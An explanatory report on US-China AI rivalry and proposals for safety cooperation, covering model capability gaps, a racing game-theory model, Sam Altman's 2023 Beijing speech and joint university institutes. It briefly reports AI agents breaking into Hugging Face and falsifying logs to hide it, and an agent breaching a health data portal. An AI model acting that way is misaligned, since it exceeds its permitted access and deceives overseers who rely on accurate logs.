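# Calls for US-China cooperation on AI research and safety

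## What cooperation on AI between the United States and China means

Most of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are in the United States and China, which compete for the technology's commercial and military advantages. Since 2023, scientists, company heads and officials in both countries have also called for the two to cooperate, most often on AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to continue talks on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about dangerous incidents.

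"Cooperation" can mean at least four things in this debate, and people who favour one often oppose another. The least demanding is talking, where each side tells the other what risks it sees, how it tests its systems, or what has gone wrong. Neither country has to change what its laboratories do, although a frank account of an incident can reveal something about a system's capabilities.

Joint research is a closer form of cooperation, in which American and Chinese scientists work on the same problem, share data or code, and publish together. The usual worry is that this will help a rival's companies or armed forces, since a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful to them.

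Common rules are standards that both governments apply to their own developers, such as a requirement to test models for certain dangers before release. Each government enforces the rules at home, so the other has to trust that enforcement or find a way to check it, which is called verification.

Under joint limits on development, both countries would agree not to build certain systems, or not to go beyond a certain speed or scale. A country that secretly broke the agreement might gain a lead, so verification matters far more for limits than for talks.

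Progress on one of these does not imply progress on the rest. After the September summit, experts told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the two governments might set up a system for notifying each other of incidents. They did not expect talks on technological cooperation or comprehensive AI governance. China's own proposals for global AI governance go further and include common rules and new international institutions.

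### Who takes part

On the American side, the White House sets policy and the State Department conducts diplomacy. The Department of Commerce administers the controls on chip sales to China and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests American and Chinese models. The leading developers are private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

In China, the Communist Party leadership sets the direction, the Foreign Ministry speaks for the country in international talks, and the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services that the public uses. China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions, as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute, holds a yearly conference where Chinese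 and foreign researchers meet. The main developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI.

Chinese companies publish many of their best models with open weights, which means anyone can download a model's parameters, run it privately and alter it. The leading American companies mostly keep their strongest models closed and sell access to them.

Diplomats distinguish official talks (Track 1), in which officials speak for their states, from unofficial talks (Track 2), in which scholars, scientists or former officials meet without speaking for their governments. Because officials can commit a state to something, they keep to agreed positions, and their meetings tend to stop when relations sour. Participants in unofficial talks can admit doubts and try out ideas, but they cannot bind anyone, and their influence depends on whether a government adopts their proposals.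 The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western AI scientists, are Track 2 talks. Company heads do not fit either category well, because they speak for no government but decide what their own firms build and release.

### Alignment, frontier models and export controls

Much of the proposed cooperation concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train modern systems on examples and feedback rather than writing in goals line by line, so a system may learn something other than what they intended. They may notice only when it acts in an unfamiliar situation. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity.

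A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model soon loses that status as better ones appear. GPT-4, a frontier model in March 2023, scores about 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many tests. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released as a free download in April 2026, scores about 152.

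Export controls are US rules that forbid the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China or require a licence for it. The Commerce Department introduced the first broad set in October 2022 and has revised the rules several times since. They target hardware because training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, which only a few firms can make, whereas code and published methods are easy to copy.

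To cope with limited computing power, some Chinese developers rent it from data centres elsewhere in Asia. Others use Chinese chips, which are still much weaker. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT has half the memory of Nvidia's Rubin R200 and moves data to and from it at about a fifth of the speed. Developers can also save computing power through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation. The United States has been closing off these options. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting out computing power, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed its releases as a result.

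### How far apart the models are

Epoch AI provides the most direct comparison of the two countries. Since 2023, every model at the top of its index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The comparison runs only to about the end of 2025.

Epoch AI found that open models lagged the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better. This test was generous to open models because Epoch recalculated the uncertain scores many times from resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's central estimate has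 to be higher, the lag grows to six months. A rougher calculation gives a similar lag of nearly seven months, since the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The gap between open and closed models is currently a fair proxy for the gap between China and the United States, because the strongest open models of early 2026 were Chinese. The proxy is imperfect, since Alibaba keeps some of its models closed and OpenAI and Google have published open ones. Epoch also gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and the closed laboratories do not always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but warns that poor hosting by outside providers may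 make Chinese models look weaker on private tests than they are.

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice of tests matters. On the results that DeepSeek chose to publish, the model was about two months behind the leading American models when it came out in April 2026. CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months, using a list of tests that it had fixed in advance and that included some with unpublished questions. The model scored 97% on a public mathematics competition, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on PortBench, an unpublished software task. CAISI is an agency of the US government, one of the competitors, but its use of tests that no developer could have trained on is a strong reason to prefer its figure to DeepSeek's.

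Hacking skill matters more to the safety argument than a general score because hacking can do damage across borders. The most careful public comparison is the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which placed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, four to seven months behind the leading closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model's hacking ability to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and its general ability to that of a model six months older.

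AISI treats the network attack results as weaker evidence because they come from a small number of simulated networks with no active defenders. The institute also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them. A larger limit is that the comparison includes only American models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and the open models might not catch up with them as quickly as they did with their predecessors.

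*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks that called for an exploit, a working attack on a software flaw, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that a later Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview had first done five months earlier. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but an independent measurement found a similar gap. In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of hacking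 skills.

Some widely repeated figures make the gap look much smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7%. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 3%, based on DeepSeek scoring 81.1 on the LiveBench test against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) bases its claim on Kimi K3 beating the top American models in a test of front-end coding, though the model did much worse on hacking that same month. A percentage difference in test scores doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months, and it shrinks as models approach the top of the scale. On the Artificial Analysis index, which Tom's Hardware cited later in the autumn, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, a difference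 of 28%.

Going by the 2026 evidence, China seems most likely to be four to eight months behind the United States in AI. The higher figures come from tests that developers cannot prepare for. Tom's Hardware expects the lag to reach up to nine months as export controls take hold, but that is a trade publication's projection.

### The argument for cooperation, and a test of it

The basic argument for cooperation is that an accident or a rogue system in one country can harm the other, because software crosses borders. In 2026, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists work in which Epoch researchers used GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, to turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. AISI points out that a company can no longer monitor a model's users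 or withdraw the model once it has published the weights.

The other part concerns the race between developers. A developer that fears a rival will overtake it has a reason to shorten its tests and release sooner, and the rival then has the same reason. Both may take risks that neither would have chosen alone.

A small invented game helps test how far this argument goes. Each country chooses either to be careful or to race, and the numbers represent how good each result is for that country.

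| What the two countries do | Payoffs if racing is safe for the racer (US, China) | Payoffs if a lone racer risks an accident (US, China) |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| The US races, China is careful | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| The US is careful, China races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If racing is safe for the racer, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing brings a payoff of 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a racing rival. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful does not change the payoffs. The countries would have to change them, for example with inspections and penalties that make secret racing worse than being careful. If they face the same choice repeatedly,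 the threat of a return to racing can also keep both careful, but only if each can see what the other did and no single victory settles the contest.

Now suppose that a country racing against a careful rival runs a one-in-five risk of an accident that would lose it 10 points. Its average payoff falls from 4 to 2, so being careful becomes the best response to a careful rival. Racing is still the best response to a racing rival, so each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If *p* is the probability that the rival will be careful, being careful brings 3*p* on average, while racing brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Being careful is better when *p* is above one half.

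In that situation communication can be enough, since it only has to raise each side's confidence that the other will be careful above one half. It may still fail, because a country that intends to race also does better if its rival is careful (a payoff of 2 instead of 1), and so has a reason to make the same reassuring statements as an honest one. Information that the other side can check is therefore more useful than a pledge.

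The risk of harm from a rival's accident gives a country a reason to help the rival be safe, but no reason to slow down itself. If a Chinese accident would make the United States lose 2 points, it would lose them whether or not it was racing too. The United States does have a reason to want China to be careful, and perhaps to share warnings or safety methods. A country benefits from its own restraint only when racing puts that country itself at risk.

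The disagreement over cooperation is partly about which column of the table describes the real situation. Those who think the first country to build much stronger AI will gain a lasting advantage and can manage the dangers see the prisoner's dilemma and expect little from dialogue, while those who think the system may escape its own developer's control see the other game. The incidents of 2026 are evidence that developers can lose control of their agents, but they do not settle the disagreement, and the damage was small compared with the advantage that the racers hope to gain.

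Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because if they slowed further, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. On this view, a lead of some months gives the United States time to be careful without falling behind. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation.

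Beliefs about the gap between US and Chinese AI may matter more than its actual size. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington said stricter export controls and measures against distillation would put the United States further ahead and so make it more comfortable with slowing down. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

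## Sam Altman's 2023 speech in Beijing and what OpenAI did next

On 10 June 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke by video to the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and asked Chinese scientists to help make advanced AI safe. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT little more than six months earlier, and Altman was touring more than 20 countries to argue for international rules on AI. Longport's notice *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), published the day before, billed the talk as his first to a Chinese audience.

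The Ministry of Science and Technology and Beijing's local government back BAAI, Zheng reported for Bloomberg in *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister from that ministry, spoke at the conference's opening ceremony, as did a deputy mayor of Beijing, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023). Wu led China's delegation to the AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain later that year.

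### The speech

Altman opened a day-long forum on AI safety and alignment. The programme paired Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had called on governments to regulate AI, with Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently left Google and begun to warn about AI, gave the closing lecture. Max Tegmark of MIT, Yann LeCun of Meta and speakers from Anthropic and Nvidia appeared elsewhere at the conference. ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, reported about a dozen prominent American and British participants. The Chinese speakers included staff of Huawei and the speech-recognition company iFlytek, both under US sanctions.

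Altman asked his listeners to imagine that within ten years artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI that surpasses human experts in nearly every field, might produce more than the largest companies do. He argued that the consequences of misalignment would grow as developers came closer to AGI. He said that China "has some of the best AI talent in the world" and that alignment was hard enough to need the best minds from everywhere.

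The fullest account of the speech, Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), describes two proposals. Altman said countries should agree on international norms and standards through an inclusive process, so that the same guidelines apply everywhere. He also said they should cooperate to build verifiable trust that others are developing powerful systems safely. He admitted that this would be difficult and suggested that scientists start by sharing more of what they learn about AGI safety, while respecting intellectual property rights. That condition in practice would let each company decide how much to reveal.

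Altman described OpenAI's work to make GPT-4 a helpful and safe assistant, and its research on scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. He also spoke about politics in general terms, saying that "great powers may have their share of differences" but had found ways to cooperate on what mattered even in the worst times.

In the question period, Altman said that making AI safe for everyone required understanding what users in different countries want. Asked about open source, he said OpenAI was discussing releasing more models but had no particular model or timetable in mind, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2023). Zheng reported that Altman linked such releases to OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025.

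### The proposal for an international authority

Altman had spent the previous four weeks making a similar case to other audiences. On 16 May he proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that the government consider licensing or registering AI models above a certain level of capability (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). He wanted developers to test such models before release and publish the results, and he asked senators to examine how licensing could work worldwide, possibly with oversight by an intergovernmental body.

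Six days later, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published the company's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought superintelligence, meaning systems dramatically more capable than AGI, would need oversight like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect the project's systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and limit how widely the systems were deployed. They thought tracking computing power and energy use might make this enforceable.

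They proposed that companies first adopt some of the future authority's requirements voluntarily, and that individual countries then put them into law. Separately, the leading projects might agree to limit how fast AI capability could grow each year, or major governments might set up a single project that many of the existing ones would join. Companies and open-source developers working below the threshold would need no licence.

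The authority would also let each country decide what AI systems may output. This would have removed one obstacle to Chinese membership, since China's internet regulator had proposed in April 2023 that chatbot output reflect "socialist core values". The proposal for the authority did not name China or any other country.

In Beijing, Altman asked for much less. Synced, Bloomberg and Global Times do not report him calling for inspectors, licences or a limit on the growth of AI capabilities. Global Times mentions his IAEA comparison, but in a passage about an open letter he had signed in May, so he may not have repeated it at the conference.

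### What he offered and what he kept back

Altman's speech covered three of the four kinds of cooperation (talks, joint research and common rules) but not joint limits. He proposed joint research only on safety and didn't yet say what the common rules would contain. He offered no model, code or computing power, and he named no Chinese partner. OpenAI doesn't appear to have started a joint research programme with BAAI or any other Chinese institute afterwards.

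Altman had already told the Senate that OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft, partly to protect its intellectual property. ChatGPT was not available in China either. Zheng pointed to the Chinese data and censorship rules that had long kept out Western internet services. ETCentric noted that OpenAI itself did not offer ChatGPT there, though some Chinese users had found ways around this.

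Altman could not offer advanced chips, because OpenAI was a customer for them and US export controls already restricted their sale to China. He does not seem to have mentioned those controls, although they were the most important restriction on the researchers he was addressing.

### How China and the United States received it

Synced reported a full hall and loud applause. Global Times opened its report with Altman's praise for Chinese talent and quoted him at length, but it also interviewed Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who was less hopeful. Wang said that Chinese experts understood how urgent regulation was, but that an international rule would be hard to agree on while some Americans were "hyping" a Chinese threat. He said cooperation might still be possible in certain areas. He urged some countries to give up "small courtyards and high walls", a reference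 to the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a narrow set of technologies.

American critics objected to China as a partner. Three days after the speech, Geoffrey Cain, a journalist whom China had expelled in 2017 while he was researching its surveillance system, testified before another Senate subcommittee. In *America, the Vanguard of Democracy, Must Stand Up to China’s AI Totalitarianism*, Cain (2023) called it "mind-boggling" to seek help with safety from a state that had used AI to persecute the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. He singled out the speakers from Huawei and iFlytek and told Altman to find out whom he would be working with. He argued that American technologists who cooperated too eagerly would unintentionally help the Communist Party. Among other measures, he proposed prison for American executives who work with a Chinese partner to develop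 AI that the Party is likely to use for repression.

The conservative media watchdog NewsBusters made a similar complaint in *WHAT?* (2023) and urged readers to demand that Altman stop promoting China as a partner. It treated his call for "knowledge-sharing" as an offer to the Communist Party, but Altman had spoken of researchers. That distinction is only a limited defense, because BAAI depends on state support and Chinese law can oblige companies to assist the state.

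Cain's evidence concerned cameras, facial recognition and police databases, and Altman had not offered help with any of these. But the methods that make a chatbot follow its developer's wishes work just as well when the developer wants it to avoid discussing Tiananmen Square. Researchers who share alignment techniques can't choose how others will use them. Altman would presumably have answered that a powerful system no one controls is worse for Americans than one China controls, but he did not make that argument in Beijing.

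Some members of Congress already had both fears. After Altman's May hearing, Republican congressman Mike Gallagher told Fox News that the overall risk was China winning the AI race and the other risk was losing control of the technology (*Lawmakers reveal AI concerns over 'future of humanity'*).

### OpenAI and China in 2024 and 2025

Chinese media were still reporting Altman's remarks warmly a year later. 腾讯科技's *奥特曼谈AI的机遇与人类自我反思,顺便夸了中国* (2024), an article from Tencent's news service, covered his video interview at a United Nations-backed summit in Geneva. The last part of its headline translates as "praised China in passing". He had predicted that China would have its own large language models, with a local character.

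Later in June 2024, OpenAI wrote to developers in China that it would block their access to its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. The block took effect on 9 July. OpenAI was enforcing an existing rule, since China had never been on its list of supported countries, but many Chinese developers had until then reached the models through intermediaries. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu AI quickly offered to help developers switch to Chinese models.

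On 25 July Altman published an essay in the Washington Post, *Who will control the future of AI?* He argued that the world had to choose between democratic AI, led by the United States and its allies, and authoritarian AI, with no third option. He recommended stronger security at American laboratories, large investment in data centres and power, and clearer rules on exports of chips and models. But he also wrote that setting global norms for AI would require the United States to keep up a dialogue with China, and he again mentioned the IAEA as a possible model.

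OpenAI took a harder line in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's own. In a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled and compared the risk of relying on it to that of relying on Huawei. It wanted the United States to encourage its closest partners to ban Chinese AI equipment and any Chinese models that endangered privacy or intellectual property. By then OpenAI was also accusing DeepSeek of distillation. In a second submission, in October, OpenAI noted that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51, and asked the government to help the country build 100 gigawatts a year.

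These arguments also served the company's interests. NonZero Newsletter mocked OpenAI for asking Washington for tax credits, loans, guarantees and purchase agreements in the name of competition with China. It asked ChatGPT to summarise the company's position, and ChatGPT replied that OpenAI treated the cost of complying with regulation as a national security risk that benefited China. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) disputed the premise, arguing that Chinese strategy prioritised long-term development goals over AGI.

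Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing about competition with China. He warned against rules that would slow American companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Two years earlier he had endorsed licences for powerful models, but when senators asked about government approval before release, he called it "disastrous", according to Tech Brew (2025). Brown (2025) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress* that he wanted the rest of the world to adopt the whole range of American AI technology.

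### Did Altman change his mind?

Altman changed his position on regulation at home, or at least what he asked for. His 2023 licensing proposal applied only to models above a high threshold, and he was already resisting rules on ordinary products. In London that May, he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if a proposed law held companies accountable for how people used their systems. But frontier models had become far more capable by 2025, so if he still held his earlier view, a licence for the most powerful ones should have seemed more necessary to him.

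Altman's position on China changed less than his tone. Less than four weeks before the Beijing speech, he told a Senate hearing that developing AI with democratic values "means that US leadership is critical" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He also suggested there that American power over the chip supply would let the United States set international standards that other countries would have to join. Those views were consistent with asking for Chinese help on safety, under rules largely written by Washington, while OpenAI kept its models to itself. His 2024 essay combined rivalry and dialogue in much the same way.

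The second reading, that safety cooperation and commercial rivalry were always compatible, therefore better fits what Altman said about China, but it does not fit all of OpenAI's conduct. The 2023 plan called for national rules first and then an international authority. Once Altman opposed government approval of models in the United States, there was no American system for an international body to extend, and Beijing had little reason to accept inspections that American companies had avoided at home. Only the dialogue and whatever safety research OpenAI chose to publish remained of his Beijing programme.

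It's hard to tell how much of the shift came from conviction. DeepSeek's success gave OpenAI a commercial reason to emphasise the Chinese threat, and the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, was much less receptive to regulation than its predecessor. Either would probably have pushed Altman in the same direction. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, he agreed with Amodei that developers needed to control the pace of frontier AI, so his views on restraint may depend a good deal on how dangerous his company's latest models look.

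## Joint university institutes and the science agreement

When Altman asked for joint safety research in 2023, he named no Chinese partner, though American universities already had many. Some had opened joint institutes in China with local universities, and the two governments had maintained a science agreement since 1979. Since 2024, at least eight universities have given up their institutes, and the governments have excluded AI from the agreement.

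### How a joint institute works

A joint institute is a school or research centre in China that an American and a Chinese university run together. It can be a separate legal entity, as NYU Shanghai is, or a college inside an existing Chinese university. Most partnerships only share a degree programme in a single field. There are more than 1,500 such arrangements, with over 300 American universities among the foreign partners, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *CCP on the Quad* (2024).

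The House of Representatives set up the committee in 2023 to examine competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Republican staff wrote the report with the House education committee, and they wanted the institutes closed. The report is still a useful source on how the institutes operate, because Berkeley and Georgia Tech gave the investigators internal documents.

Chinese law requires a Chinese majority on an institute's board or management committee, and the Communist Party has a cell inside the institute. The Chinese side also provides most of the money. The committee gives these figures for two institutes in Shenzhen, the technology centre next to Hong Kong.

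| | Georgia Tech Shenzhen Institute | Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese university | Tianjin University | Tsinghua University |
| Seats on the governing body (Chinese side, American side) | 5, 3 | 7, 4 |
| Money from the Shenzhen government | $8.6 million | $52 million in 2014, at least $220 million by 2018 |
| Money from the Chinese university | $1.5 million | $19 million |

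Georgia Tech itself put in $28,000. American universities mainly contribute their professors, their courses and their name. The professors often spend at least eight weeks a year at the institute while keeping their posts at home, and some also hold US government research grants.

Students can often earn the American university's degree without leaving China. Georgia Tech awarded its own degrees in Shenzhen. The University of Houston awards its degrees to students at its 1,200-student engineering institute with Dalian Maritime University, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties* (2025). By law, the institutes must mainly serve Chinese citizens.

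Contracts largely determine who owns the research results. The Tsinghua-Berkeley institute signed a $19 million research agreement with a subsidiary of Tongfang, whose companies supply the Chinese military. The agreement gave the subsidiary priority in commercialising the institute's intellectual property.

National rules can complicate such contracts. Until 2019, Chinese regulations on imported technology gave ownership of any improvement to the party that made it, according to *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), an article on China IPR, a blog about Chinese intellectual property law. A Chinese laboratory that improved an American method could therefore keep the improvement, although the 1979 science agreement called for a fair division. The United States challenged the regulations at the World Trade Organization in 2018, and China revised them the next year.

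### Georgia Tech in Shenzhen

Georgia Tech is a public university in Atlanta that does a good deal of research for the US military. A summer programme it ran in China in 2009 grew into a joint graduate programme in Shenzhen in 2014. In December 2016, Georgia Tech agreed with Tianjin University and the Shenzhen government to turn the graduate programme into a full institute.

The partners seem to have wanted different things from the institute. Georgia Tech described an educational mission that followed US government priorities. Shenzhen wanted "world-class universities", and the House committee found that the plans included research, technology transfer and support for new businesses.

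In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put Tianjin University on its Entity List, which means American suppliers need a licence to send it certain goods, software or technology. The department had accused the university of stealing trade secrets, according to ABC News' *US-China research has given Beijing's military technology a boost, House GOP says*. The listing did not require Georgia Tech to leave, because the export rules exempt fundamental research, meaning work that scientists intend to publish openly.

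Georgia Tech began a review, dropped a planned doctoral programme and capped student numbers at a tenth of its original target. Its partners in Shenzhen kept recruiting. Shenzhen Daily's *GTSI welcomes new students from around the world* (2021) reports that more than 150 new postgraduates arrived in August 2021, the first year the institute formally recruited worldwide. They could study computer science, electrical and computer engineering, environmental engineering or analytics.

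In May 2024, the House committee wrote to Georgia Tech about its semiconductor research with Tianjin University (Martina, 2024, *Georgia Tech to end China partnerships following concerns over military ties*). *GT Shenzhen closes campus after decade in China*, in the student newspaper Technique, also names the Senate Armed Services Committee.

The semiconductor work is the most serious part of the case. A Georgia Tech professor, unnamed in the House report, had helped make what the investigators called the first functional semiconductor from graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The scientists wrote that they had done most of the work at a nanotechnology centre in China, and they credited funding from Tianjin University, China's education ministry and a Georgia Tech institute that the US Department of Defense supports. This research appears to have been separate from the Shenzhen institute,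 since Martina describes partnerships in both Tianjin and Shenzhen.

On 6 September 2024 Georgia Tech announced that it would leave the Shenzhen institute and seek to end its degrees there. It promised that the roughly 300 students already admitted could finish, and it kept its summer study programme in the city. It said the partnership was "no longer tenable" because Tianjin University was still on the Entity List. Congressional pressure is the more likely trigger, since Tianjin had been on the list for almost four years and Georgia Tech had stayed in the partnership until Congress started asking questions.

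The committees published their report later that month. Georgia Tech called the report's claims "unsubstantiated" and told ABC News that there had been no research at the institute, no help with technology transfer and no federal money for China.

The report doesn't really contradict Georgia Tech on the first of these points. Its evidence about Shenzhen mostly concerns teaching, internships and conferences. Nine professors who taught there between 2018 and 2024 had managed more than 140 federal grants over their careers, at least 65 of which were active while they were teaching. One taught signal processing, which is used in both mobile phones and radar, while finishing research on it for the US Air Force.

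Whether this counts as technology transfer depends on what the professors taught. A graduate course in signal processing draws mainly on published knowledge, and a Chinese student could take a similar one in Atlanta. The report doesn't show that any professor taught unpublished results from a military project.

A robotics conference that the institute hosted in 2019 looks worse, because dozens of people from Chinese military institutions took part and researchers from the army's Rocket Force University of Engineering presented work on hypersonic weapons. Georgia Tech may have learned as much from the conference as its guests did, but it had lent its name to an event where military researchers could present such work and meet civilian engineers.

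### Berkeley and Michigan

The University of California, Berkeley, had more to explain because its institute in Shenzhen did research, with AI as one of its main subjects. Berkeley, Tsinghua University and the Shenzhen government agreed to establish the institute in 2015, and dozens of Berkeley professors went there to lead projects and train graduate students. Fourteen of them worked on US federal grants worth more than $18.5 million while they were active at the institute.

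The investigators searched for papers that the institute's researchers had written with the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of Chinese universities that spend about half of their research budgets on military projects. They found 107 with the Harbin Institute of Technology, 81 with Beihang University and 129 with the other five. The total of 317 may count some papers twice, and many may have had no military purpose. But one of the Harbin projects dealt with infrared target detection, and its three Harbin authors worked on aerospace engineering.

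The sanctioned company Huawei sat on the institute's industrial advisory board. The University of California told the committee that it had stopped all projects with Huawei in July 2019. But the committee found dozens of projects between Huawei and the institute, most of them after 2021. Berkeley's rules apparently did not bind the institute's Chinese staff, and Berkeley had only four of the 11 votes on the board.

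Shortly before the report came out, Berkeley told the committees that it had begun to give up its ownership of the institute. That stopped future American contributions but could not recover what Berkeley had already brought to Shenzhen. Tsinghua had built a larger graduate school there in 2018, based partly on the joint institute, and the school and the institute shared professors.

The University of Michigan's institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong University is the third well-known case. Michigan had closed it by September 2025, when the committee published its second report. The committee had much less evidence about research in this case than in the other two. It objected to compulsory political courses and military training, which Chinese universities commonly require, and to a faculty visit to a state rocket manufacturer. It also cited five Chinese nationals with links to the institute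 or to Shanghai Jiao Tong whom US prosecutors had charged over an incident at Camp Grayling, a military training site in Michigan. The charges are a reason to worry about spying by exchange students, but they have little to do with who owns an institute or what its laboratories study.

The committee had singled out 21 joint institutes as the riskiest and opened inquiries into nine of them. The universities behind eight of the nine, including Pittsburgh and Illinois, withdrew. Duke kept the ninth, its university in Kunshan, open. In September 2025, 13 of the 21 institutes still appeared to be running. Few universities seem to have been willing to defend a joint institute under congressional investigation, however strong or weak the evidence against it.

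### The count of joint papers

The committee's broader charge was that the US government had funded research that helped the Chinese military. To test this, investigators searched for papers that acknowledged funding from the DOD or the intelligence agencies and had at least one co-author at a Chinese institution. They found 8,829 papers with DOD funding between 2014 and 2024, and 185 with intelligence funding.

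AI and autonomous systems accounted for 695 of the DOD papers, or about 8%. Advanced materials was the largest category, with 2,194. These figures cover only papers funded by DOD, so the total number of joint AI papers must be far higher. A similar search for papers funded by the National Science Foundation found more than 30,000 in all subjects, and the committee estimated more than 70,000 for the whole US government.

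The annual number of DOD papers peaked in 2018, and the committee expected a little over 500 for 2024. Joint publications in all fields have also fallen since 2018, according to *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Chinese scientists became the most frequent foreign co-authors of American researchers in 2015, ahead of the British. Despite the decline, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) still ranked China as America's largest partner by co-authored papers.

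More than 2,000 of the DOD papers had co-authors from what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base. The committee defines that base broadly, including both nuclear weapons laboratories and about 60 universities that a defence agency helps to supervise, among them Tsinghua and Peking University. These two employ many of China's best computer scientists, so a strict ban on working with the whole category would end most of the AI collaboration that American researchers are likely to want.

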